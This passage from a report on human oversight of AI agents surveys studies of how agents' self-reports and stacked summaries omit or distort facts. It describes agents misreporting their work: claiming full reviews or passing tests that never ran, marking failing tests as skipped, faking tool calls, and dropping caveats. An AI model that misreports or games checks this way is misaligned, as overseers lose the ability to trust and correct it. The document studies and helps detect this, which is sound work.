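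The other 1,100 participants faced choices in which one option was sometimes the existing arrangement. People favoured the existing option in two of the three problems, and the demanding chat made no clear difference. In the billing project, keeping the old system running is the existing arrangement, but a summary could also present the switch-off as the agreed plan and the delay as a departure from it. These participants responded to a chatbot's wording of a problem, not to a summary of a longer record.

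Pilli and Nallur also asked language models to predict each participant's choice. The models reproduced the overall pattern of framing effects, with OpenAI's GPT-4 family doing better than GPT-5, but their predictions of individual choices were of mixed quality. A team could use simulated readers to try out its questions cheaply, but relying on them for the test result would be risky, particularly as ChatGPT-5 interpreted general claims more broadly than people did in the study of generic wording described earlier.

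### Physicians and AI advice

Professionals have more training than shoppers and more reason to be careful. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American physicians a heart tracing and a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, describing chest pain. Each physician answered four questions, saw or asked for GPT-4's advice after each answer, and could then change it.

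Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the man, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. On the first question, only 12% of physicians initially chose the correct action, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department.

In the trial, GPT-4 recommended an answer to physicians who had seen the case for themselves, rather than replacing a record they hadn't read. Physicians were randomized by patient, and all of them received the AI's help, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look at the question. A group that took a second look without advice would have shown how much.

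The physicians' willingness to change their answers was useful because the advice was mostly right. When Goh and colleagues repeated the prompts on May 2024 versions of ChatGPT, the model sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days instead of the emergency department. The trial did not give physicians wrong advice, so we can't tell from it how many would have resisted it. In the earlier study of message drafts, most physicians let planted errors through, which gives some reason for concern.

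Physicians in the trial saw the heart tracing as an image, but GPT-4 could then accept only text, so the researchers gave it a description that explicitly mentioned a subtle abnormality. Some physicians appear to have missed this in the image. Goh and colleagues doubt that this explains the gain, because the patient's risk category would be the same with or without the abnormality. Still, the description is an example of a summary that included a fact readers of the record overlooked, and a fair reader test has to allow for that result.

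### From shoppers to principals

None of these experiments asked people to decide about work that an AI agent had done. A principal differs from a shopper or a search user in some ways that make the results more likely to apply and in others that make them less likely to apply.

Tone may matter less to principals than it did to participants in the purchase experiment. Professionals answer for their decisions, and many have explicit criteria. A principal who requires every balance check to run before a system goes offline will not be swayed by a cheerful summary. The participants, by contrast, were considering cheap products and lost nothing if they chose badly. But professional training does not remove framing effects altogether, as physicians' answers to the disease problem showed.

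In the search experiment, people who knew a topic well were harder to persuade with a summary of benefits. Knowledge of the subject may protect principals less. A finance director who knows a lot about billing systems may know nothing about what the agents did last Tuesday. Most adults have heard something about raw milk or fluoride before they read a summary, but the assistant's summary may be the principal's only information about the 200 unchecked accounts, which would leave the principal little reason to depart from it.

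The record is also harder to reach than in the search experiment, where people could see the other side of the argument without leaving the page. A principal may need minutes to find a single fact in a log. Some principals also read summaries after a demanding day of other decisions, the condition that most resembles the demanding chats.

On balance, the experiments make it likely that an assistant's emphasis can affect a principal's decision when the case is close. But the sizes of the effects can't be assumed to hold for typical reports on agents' work. The effect of a quarter of a standard deviation comes from summaries written under an instruction to be one-sided, and the 32-point effect comes from summaries that reversed the tone of their source.

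There is even less evidence on omissions. No experiment in this section removed a single decisive fact from an otherwise accurate summary, which is the most important fault in the billing example. A principal with strict criteria can ignore a cheerful tone but can't apply a rule to a fact that the summary leaves out. Omissions could therefore shift decisions much more than emphasis does, and a small test could be enough to detect the effect. A company could use the log of a finished project, giving half the readers the assistant's summary and the other half the same summary with the sentence "The balance check did not run for 200 accounts" added. If the extra sentence cut approvals from 80% to 50%, 39 readers per group would be enough to detect the difference.

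## Checking an agent's report of its own work

A model that summarises search results or a 1919 strike took no part in what it describes, but the billing summary may have been written by one of the agents that moved the accounts. The agent that switched off the balance check would then also decide whether to mention it.

If an agent wrongly concludes that a repair worked, its report will probably repeat the mistake. Training may also favour reports that look like success. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, suggest that graders may score a convincing report above one that admits a gap. They did not test this, but they note that OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

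On the other hand, agents leave records that a principal can compare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich work with three of them:

- The *stated plan* is what the agent writes that it will do.
- The *action log* lists the tool calls the agent made. The software that runs the agent records them as they happen.
- The *self-report* is the agent's closing message to the user.

An agent writes both its plan and its self-report, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of what happened. The log is better evidence, though agents can sometimes tamper with it. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

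### How much of the log a report mentions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to extract the planned steps from each agent's messages and the claims from its self-report. They then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, using simple rules for claims that named a file or command and the model for most of the rest. For a log $L$ and a report $R$, their measure of omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

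$\text{Om}(L, R) = 1 - \dfrac{|\{a \in L : \exists c \in R,\ \text{match}(c) = a\}|}{|L|}$.

Across 5,115 sessions the average was 0.906, so the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions, or about one in eleven.

The figure depends heavily on the lengths of the log and the report. The median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so "I updated all twelve handlers" would count as a reference to one action. A four-claim report can therefore be counted as referring to at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%, however candid the agent is.

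Most of the missing actions are probably ones no principal would want to read about, such as opening a file. The report's usefulness depends on which four claims the agent makes. The omission score counts every action equally, so, like unweighted coverage, it can't show whether the report mentions the important actions.

The second measure, recoverability, is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted actions into six types, such as reading, writing and executing, and had a model list the types each report implied. They compared this list with the log using $F_1$, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and surplus items. The average was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

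Length also limits this score. A reader who correctly listed four actions from a log of 59 would score $2 \times 4 / (4 + 59) = 0.127$, and the median in the study was 0.143. A typical report therefore scores about as well as a short, accurate one could. A thin report is also weak evidence of a problem. Recoverability had no relationship with how far the agent had departed from its plan, and omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

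### The check that failed

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count the unsupported claims by having the model judge whether the log supported each claim that the rules couldn't place. They then judged 99 of those claims by hand without seeing the model's verdicts. Their judgments matched the model's on 56% of them, with a kappa of 0.185, which is too little agreement to rely on the model for this count.

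| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Hand check: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Hand check: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 67% of the claims, but the hand check accepted only 36%. The two researchers therefore draw no conclusion from the model's overall result that 35.3% of claims lacked support. Their hand check suggests the true share is higher.

The 9.4% omission figure still holds despite the failed check, although it uses some of the same model's matches. A lenient model links too many claims to actions, which makes reports look more complete than they are. The model also rejected seven supported claims, which would have the opposite effect, but there are far fewer of these errors. The limit set by length doesn't depend on the model's decisions. However, a principal can learn little from the figure about whether the report left out anything important.

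### Reports that lean towards the plan

The third measure asks whether a report resembles the plan more than the work. It starts with *divergence*, the extent to which the agent departed from its plan $P$:

$\text{Div}(P, L) = 1 - \dfrac{\text{LCS}(P, L)}{|P|}$,

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both records in the same order. Divergence is 0 if the log contains every planned step in order, and 1 if it contains none. The *repair index* then compares how much of the report fits the plan with how much of it fits the log:

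$\text{Rep} = \dfrac{\text{LCS}(R, P)}{|R|} - \dfrac{\text{LCS}(R, L)}{|R|}$.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it and reads it again, but reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. One of the three planned steps is missing from the log, so divergence is 0.33. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

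In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median index was exactly zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive value, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. But the index tended to be higher in sessions that diverged more from the plan (a correlation of 0.55), and in those that departed furthest from it, most reports resembled the plan more than the log.

Part of this rise follows from the formulas. If the log contains every planned step in order, the report shares with the log everything it shares with the plan, so the index can't be above zero. More generally, the index can't exceed $|P| \times \text{Div} / |R|$, a limit that rises with divergence. With six planned steps and four claims, the limit is 0.15 when divergence is 0.1, and 0.5 when it is 0.33. The positive values at high divergence are better evidence than the rise, because they are possible under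 the formulas but don't follow from them.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not infer that agents intend to mislead. A model might use the plan as an outline for its report, or training might favour a coherent story, and their data can't separate these explanations. Abandoning a plan is not a fault either. On average, agents dropped 27.7% of their planned steps, and divergence from the plan did not predict whether a developer later changed the code. The practical risk is that a principal who approved a plan will read a report that matches it and assume the agent carried it out.

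### False completion reports

A *false completion report* claims or strongly implies that the agent finished a task when the record of its actions doesn't support that. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, a work on detecting such reports, define it with two yes/no judgments. For a task $x$, a record of actions $\tau$ and a final report $R$, let $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ be 1 if the record supports completion and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ be 1 if the report claims it. The report is false when

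$\phi_{\text{exec}}(x, \tau) < \phi_{\text{report}}(x, R)$.

An agent that fails and admits it scores 0 on both, so its report counts as faithful. An agent's report also counts as faithful if the agent couldn't open the required file, used another source and disclosed the change. The definition applies regardless of intent, and it doesn't cover the opposite case, where an agent finishes the work without claiming to.

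*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) checks an agent's claim of success against the final state of the system rather than against the agent's actions. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, agents claimed success in 75.8% of their failures when their design had them explicitly signal completion. Other models asked to judge the work often accepted these false claims because they treated a confident closing message as evidence of completion.

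Admissions of failure seem much more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can build other agents, nine of the builders' final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. A principal can usually accept an agent's admission that it did not finish and check only claims of completion.

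### How often reports of real work are wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 randomly sampled reports by hand against the conversations and tool records that preceded them. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24%). The sessions came from the same public collection that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, but the two results are hard to reconcile. If 35% of claims lacked support and errors were independent, about 82% of reports with four claims would contain at least one unsupported claim.

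Errors probably cluster in certain reports, which would narrow the gap. The two studies also used different standards. Yang and colleagues did not count a claim as unfaithful just because the log lacked a test, and they left claims unresolved when the evidence was unavailable. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked only whether an action in the log supported the claim, so a claim based on something the user had said could fail.

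A separate set contained 339 false or unsupported claims that agents admitted or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the task. One agent added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. Resolving such problems took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's working time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

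Yang and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Astra each report and the records behind it, and asked it to find unfaithful claims. With a plain request, it scored about 80% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. When guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found, it scored 93%. Models were poor at noticing omissions in clinical notes, but here the model had specific claims to look up.

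Two larger studies count only the failures that users noticed. One of them, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had reported its own work inaccurately. Episodes became less frequent over time, but the share involving inaccurate self-reports grew.

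Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, built a taxonomy of 23 ways agents fail the people who delegate work to them. They used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. In 679 of these (10.3%), the user complained that the agent had misrepresented its actions, for example by reporting that it had updated a file when it had not.

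The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it can't show how often agents' reports are wrong. People post about experiences that annoy them, and they can't complain about a false report they believed. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, who rated the more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice and considered misrepresented actions both serious and hard to notice.

### Overclaiming an unfinished review

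Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents misreported their work on tasks they could have finished. They define *overclaiming* as a final response that claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. Twelve models reviewed collections of files in five tasks, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting mathematical proofs. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the instructions asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

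An agent got credit for a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in its context. Despite this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report was misleading, either because it claimed a complete review (52.8%) or because it did not disclose the gap (27.5%). The table shows the results for five of the models:

| Model | Runs that touched every file | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review | Incomplete runs: did not disclose the gap | Incomplete runs: admitted the gap |
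|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |

Checking each claim against the log would catch most of Claude Fable 5's misleading reports but miss most of Grok 4.6's, which make no false claim about coverage and just don't mention the unread files.

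The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether leaving some unread mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more (76.8%), but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

In a separate test on six of the models, requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents helped them cover more files. It did not make agents more honest about the reviews that were still incomplete. Agents failed to disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of those reviews, depending on the model.

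The rates apply to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce misleading reports. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against it. Another Claude model judged whether each report disclosed its gaps. A one-file task would probably produce far fewer misleading reports, but principals are most likely to rely on a report when the task is too long to check.

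### What overseers read

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly use software agents. They rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning. They concentrated on reviewing the result, and many took shortcuts:

- They treated the plan as a faithful guide to what the agent had done.
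- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed outputs, explanations and summaries of changes for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The evidence on self-reports makes the first two shortcuts risky. An agent's report may match the plan because it describes a plan the agent abandoned instead of what it did. Relying on tests is reasonable if the developer sees the results, but the agent's claim that the tests passed is only another part of its report.

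Not everyone took shortcuts, and one participant read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system. The developers also tended to give agents small tasks, which makes skimming less risky than it would be for a migration of 1,200 accounts. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so habits may have changed since.

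In *I'm Not Reading All of That* (2026), Catalan, Monderin and colleagues watched four software engineers use an agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. The engineers read the plan with some care but paid less attention once the agent began producing code and text, and two looked around the room while it worked. They checked that the Excel file was right and mostly ignored how the agent had produced it. Afterwards, none could correctly recall how many functions the script contained, and only two could explain what the first one did.

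People can use a script without counting its functions, and four people doing one easy task can't establish a general pattern. But checking the output works only when the output shows whether the work succeeded. Wrong columns in an Excel file are easy to spot, while errors in a billing system's 200 unchecked balances can go unnoticed until a customer complains.

### "All tests pass"

One of the reports that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand included the claim "All tests pass," but the agent had never run the tests. Its log contained twelve actions, in which it read files and ran several commands, all of them text searches through the test files.

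Sorting an agent's actions into broad types would not reveal a false claim that it ran tests. Running tests is an "execute" action, so other "execute" actions in the log would seem to support the claim. Someone has to look at what the commands did.

The case yields a rule: **match every outcome claim to the action that verified it**. An action claim, such as "I edited the configuration file", needs only a log entry for the edit. An outcome claim, such as "the configuration now works", needs an entry for a check and a result that supports it. About a third of the 20,641 claims in the study were outcome claims. To apply the rule:

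1. Pick out the outcome claims in the report. Words such as "works", "fixed", "complete" and "verified" are good clues.
2. For each one, write down what action would have shown it to be true, before searching the log. For "all tests pass", this is a run of the whole test suite.
3. Find that action in the log and read its result.
4. Check that it covered everything in the claim. A run of 12 tests out of 300 does not support "all".
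5. Check that nothing relevant changed afterwards.

The last step catches a subtler fault, in which the agent tested a different version from the one it delivered. In *AgentSWE*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program worked on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run. The tests are also worth checking for changes the agent made. One of the Reddit users complained that an agent, asked to make failing tests pass, had marked them to be skipped.

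When a check is missing, the claim is unproven but may still be true. The tests might all pass, or the developer might have run them outside the session. The simplest remedy is to run the tests.

In the billing project, the rule applies to the claim "99% complete". The figure is correct, but if a principal asks which action verified that the moved accounts are complete, they will look for the balance check and find that the agents switched it off for 200 accounts.

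"Failures retried" is an action claim, and the log supports it because the agents redid 38 accounts. A principal might still read it to mean that the retries solved the problem. A checker who treats that implied meaning as an outcome claim would look at the results of the retries and find the 12 accounts that are still failing. The rule would not uncover the reuse of the contractor's login, because the summary makes no claim about security.

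## Tracing what is lost when summaries are built from summaries

When one agent reports on its own work, we can match each outcome claim to the action that verified it. But several agents moved the billing accounts, so the assistant may have written its summary from other agents' reports without opening the log.

In *DiLLS*, a tool for diagnosing such systems, Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, distinguish several ways to arrange agents.

 

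In a hierarchical system, agents form a tree and pass work down and results up. In a centralised system, a single coordinator directs all the other agents. Microsoft's Magentic-One, for example, has a coordinator that directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code.

Suppose the billing project used a tree. Six workers moved 200 accounts each and reported to two team coordinators, who reported to a project coordinator, whose report the assistant used to answer the principal. A fact in the log then reached the principal only if four successive writers included it.

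### The arithmetic of four layers

If each layer keeps a share $r$ of what reaches it, the share left after $k$ layers is $r^k$. Suppose every layer keeps 95% of the headline results and 60% of the caveats:

| Layers passed | Headline results left | Caveats left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 36% |
| 3 | 86% | 22% |
| 4 | 81% | 13% |

If the workers had ten results with one caveat each, the principal would read about eight results and one caveat.

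The calculation assumes that survival at each layer is independent, so a caveat that has survived two layers is no more likely than any other to survive the third. That is doubtful when the same model writes every layer. Suppose half of the caveats each have a 90% chance of surviving a layer, perhaps because they contain a number, and the other half each have a 30% chance. The first layer still keeps 60% on average. After four layers, 66% of the first half and 1% of the second half remain, or 33% overall. In the extreme case, where the model always keeps the same 60%, all the loss happens at the first layer and the principal receives 60%.

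Shared habits therefore make the total loss smaller than the 13% estimate suggests, but they remove the same kinds of caveat every time. Another layer run by the same model would probably not preserve those caveats. The estimate can also be too optimistic, since reports often get shorter towards the top and the upper layers may keep less than 60%.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, provide a rough check on the 60%. They had eight models write reports as the chair of a British parliamentary committee, using the written evidence from 120 real inquiries. In each inquiry, they rewrote one claim from each of two witnesses to include two limitations, such as a small sample or a narrow scope. When a report cited one of these claims, it dropped both limitations 47% of the time on average, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. Reminding the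 models of a chair's duties cut the average to 33%.

A claim that kept one limitation out of two did not count as a loss, so the share of individual limitations lost must be at least as high. However, the three people who checked a sample gave estimates of the loss ranging from 14% to 85%, although their majority verdict matched the automated figure of 47%. It is therefore plausible that each layer keeps 60% of caveats, but the result is very sensitive to this guess. Four layers that each kept 80% would leave 41% of the caveats, and four that each kept 35% would leave 1.5%.

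Another of their tests shows that an extra layer may correct little. One agent read a research paper with its peer reviews and recommended whether to accept it. A second agent received the recommendation with the same paper and reviews, and made the final decision. In the cases where three vague reviews outvoted a specific one, the final decision matched the recommendation 933 times out of 944. The second agent may have had the same habits as the first or may have deferred to it, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

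### Conclusions without their grounds

A layer can pass on every conclusion correctly and still lose something the next layer needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a task in which agents judged whether things were compatible, with the specifications divided among them. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, even for models whose individual estimates were exact. Forwarding the specifications to one model gave the right answer in all 60. In another task, where the agents' readings were independent given the state of the machine they monitored, the probabilities alone were enough.

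Many reports don't even include a probability. *LProp* (2026) warns that when a handoff keeps a result but omits its uncertainty, later steps may treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise. A coordinator who reads "cause of the failures: timeout" can't tell whether the worker tested that explanation or guessed.

### Handing over unfinished work

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the loss caused by summarising from the loss caused by summarising summaries. It uses 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one game, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and must discover that two of the lamps show the correct dial settings and that one button starts a countdown. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 5. The layout changes between attempts but the rules do not, so only knowledge of the rules helps the next player.

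In the *memory* condition, one agent made eight attempts and kept everything it had seen. In the *relay* condition, eight agents made one attempt each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next agent. Each agent saw only the previous note and its own attempt. The limit left enough room to state every rule, since the designer's notes did so and agents that received them averaged at least 4.6 marks.

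The table shows average marks with no information, and over the last four attempts in the other two conditions. The final column is the gap between memory and relay as a share of what the memory agent had learned:

| Model | No information | Relay | Memory | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 19% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 40% |
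| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 games) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 39% |

For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent did on its fourth attempt. For the other two, it matched the single agent's second or third attempt.

Liu then ran two more chains to find the source of the loss. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier attempts. In the other, each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the complete record. If $M$ is the score with memory, $F$ with the full record, $C$ with notes written from the record and $R$ with the ordinary relay, then

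$M - R = (M - F) + (F - C) + (C - R)$.

The three terms are the costs of changing the agent, of compressing the record once, and of writing notes from notes. Liu measured them on the ten games where each model's loss was largest:

| Cost in marks | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the agent | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing the record once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
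| Writing notes from notes | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |
| Notes from notes, as a share of the loss | 82% | 70% | 40% |

Changing the agent caused little or no loss, and the negative figures mean that fresh agents did slightly better. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from summarising summaries, and that loss disappeared when the writer had the record. The loss from compressing once remained, and for GPT-5.6 Terra it was the larger part. These are also the games with the biggest losses. Over all 56 games, writing from the record recovered 0.39 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.64 lost marks, or 61%.

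Better instructions did not make up for the missing record. Asking GPT-6.1 Sol to revise the inherited note, or to keep a ledger of what it had confirmed and ruled out, left its score close to the ordinary relay's 1.65. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because the longer notes had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

The notes rarely lost a rule once an agent had stated it correctly. A correct fact survived into the next note 89% of the time for GPT-6.1 Sol, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Liu's explanation is that some rules take several attempts to work out, and the observations needed to infer them are lost because no single writer knows they matter.

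This loss differs from a dropped caveat, and it could also occur in the billing project. Suppose each of the six workers has two failing accounts, and all twelve customers pay in the same foreign currency. Each worker reports two unexplained failures. Nobody has omitted a known fact, but a coordinator who reads only the six reports can't see that the failures share a currency.

Liu does not claim that losses this large would occur in real work, because the games are small and artificial. The notes also passed along a line of successors doing the same task, whereas a coordinator usually combines reports from several workers. The comparison is still a good reason to let coordinators read the logs when they write their reports.

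### What the workers never hear

Information also gets lost when it is passed down to individual roles. Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *PerspectiveGap*, gave models a list of roles and a shuffled set of facts and instructions, and asked which items each role needed. The 110 scenarios covered ten layouts, from one coder with one reviewer to systems with six roles.

The models often left out the shared background to the task. Averaged across 27 models, the omission rate ranged from 12.1% to 38.7% for acting roles, such as coders, and from 17.3% to 44.9% for reviewing roles, depending on the layout. The models also gave roles material meant for other roles, such as private tests that a coder should not see.

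The researchers used their own judgment to decide what each role needed, and did not run the agents to test whether the gaps caused failures. But gaps in the instructions can plausibly lead to gaps in the reports. A worker that doesn't know the old billing system is about to go offline has little reason to mention a disabled balance check, and a reviewer without that background has little reason to ask about it. Every report above them could then faithfully summarize the one below it, and the principal would still not learn that the check was disabled.

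### Whether repeated rewriting settles

When models repeatedly rewrite a text, its wording tends to settle. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that over 15 rounds of paraphrasing, models fell into short cycles, returning to the same few versions. But a text can stop changing after it has lost most of its facts.

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver fined because his load had wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion. Errors generally accumulated, but much more slowly through French than through Thai. When the models rephrased English articles without translating them, they were still losing facts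 at the hundredth round. However, when the models were set to generate text with almost no randomness, accuracy in the French test fell slightly over two rounds and then held steady. Tighter instructions also helped preserve accuracy.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran a test closer to reporting. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news article containing 26 facts and told it to share the important parts with the next agent, repeating this for 100 relays. On average, 8.8 facts (34%) survived. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 relays, after which the number stayed at about nine. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and attributions disappeared.

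The plateau contradicts the independence assumption. If facts had kept disappearing at the rate that left 34% after about 20 relays, about 0.5% ($0.34^5$) would have remained after 100, which is less than one fact. The surviving facts were the kinds the model tends to keep. Asking it to rewrite the last message for a human reader recovered none of the lost facts. People who read relayed texts rated them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts.

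Belem and colleagues found that most changes in the certainty of scientific findings happened in the first rewrite, while changes in X-ray reports accumulated. The share of X-ray report sentences that Claude Haiku 4.5 had made more certain rose from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. Errors also build up when models edit documents. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that even leading models had corrupted an average of 25% of the content after 20 rounds of editing.

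A reporting system with four layers may never reach a plateau, so the losses in the first few rewrites matter most to its principal.

### Following one fact upward

The way to find where a system loses information is to trace a fact through it:

1. Choose a fact from the log that would change the decision, and copy out the entry. Do this before reading any of the reports.
2. Collect every report between the log and the principal. The system has to store these messages, or the trace can show only that the fact disappeared somewhere.
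3. Start with the worker's report and go up one layer at a time. At each layer, copy the words that refer to the fact and mark it as present, weakened or absent.
4. Record the layer where the fact first becomes weaker and the layer where it disappears.
5. Check whether the agent at that layer had access to the log or only to the report below.

For the disabled balance check, the trace might look like this:

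| Layer | Words that refer to the check | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Balance check off for 200 accounts after timeout | |
| Worker | "Skipped balance check on 200 accounts (timeout)" | Present |
| Team coordinator | "Some checks deferred" | Weakened |
| Project coordinator | None | Absent |
| Assistant | None | Absent |

The fact that 200 balances are unconfirmed disappears in the project coordinator's summary, but the problem began one layer lower, when the team coordinator reported "some checks deferred." The project coordinator could not have learned about the 200 balances from that phrase, so the team coordinator's report is the one to correct.

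Starting from the log matters because reports can bias whoever investigates them. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, had a model trace where a fault had entered a chain of agents. When none of the agents had named the true origin, the model found it in 4.1% of cases from their reports and in 60.3% from the raw documentation. Removing the agents' conclusions from the reports raised its success rate in these cases from 4.1% to 45.2%. It also lowered the rate from 70.5% to 55.7% when the agents had been right, so their conclusions are worth reading after the log.

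Software can make the search quicker. Sheng and colleagues' tool shows an agent system's work as a plan, then as actions, then as log entries. With the tool, twelve developers found more errors in a faulty system than with the log entries alone. The plan and actions are summaries written by a model, so a fact missing from them may still be in the log.

Tracing a single fact identifies one weak point, while tracing 20 caveats measures a system's real retention rates, which can replace the invented 60%. If 12 caveats survive the first layer, 7 the second, 4 the third and 3 the fourth, every layer is losing information, and removing a layer or giving the coordinators the log should help. If 12 survive the first layer and the same 12 reach the principal, the other eight were lost in the workers' reports.

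## Working out how much of the principal's picture the assistant writes

The team coordinator who turned 200 skipped balance checks into "some checks deferred" did something that office staff were doing long before language models existed. In *Organizations*, first published in 1958, March and Simon (1993) use the term *uncertainty absorption* for drawing a conclusion from a body of evidence and passing it on without the evidence. The recipient can then judge the conclusion by little except how far they trust its source. The more often this happens on the way to the principal, the more the decision depends on whoever drew the conclusions.

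### Who decides when the principal signs

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. A principal can always overrule a subordinate. But if she knows little about the options and the subordinate's goals are close enough to hers, she approves the proposal because that is likely to turn out better than choosing blindly.

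In their model, the principal learns enough to choose for herself with probability $E$, and the subordinate does so with probability $e$, so the subordinate has real authority in a share $(1-E)e$ of decisions. If a principal knows the case independently one time in ten and her assistant is well informed nine times in ten, the assistant has real authority in 81% of decisions, even though the principal signs all of them.

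The principal chooses how much to find out, and does best when

$(1 - \alpha e)B = g_P'(E)$,

where $B$ is what she gains from her own preferred option, $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gain she can expect from the subordinate's preferred option, and $g_P'(E)$ is the cost of finding out a little more. The left side shrinks as the subordinate becomes better informed or closer to her in aims. With $e$ at 0.9, it falls from $0.55B$ to $0.19B$ as $\alpha$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. So a principal who reads fewer logs as her assistant improves may be acting sensibly. The difficulty is that she has to estimate $\alpha$, and if she judges past projects by the assistant's accounts of them, the estimate will be too high whenever those accounts leave out what went wrong.

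Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in leaving subordinates some control, because people who expect their boss to overrule them put less effort into finding good proposals. That argument depends on subordinates benefiting from their preferred project, such as through better career prospects, and it is unclear whether it applies to an AI agent.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to commercial AI and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), for a sign-off to be more than a formality, the person approving must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override or escalate the recommendation.

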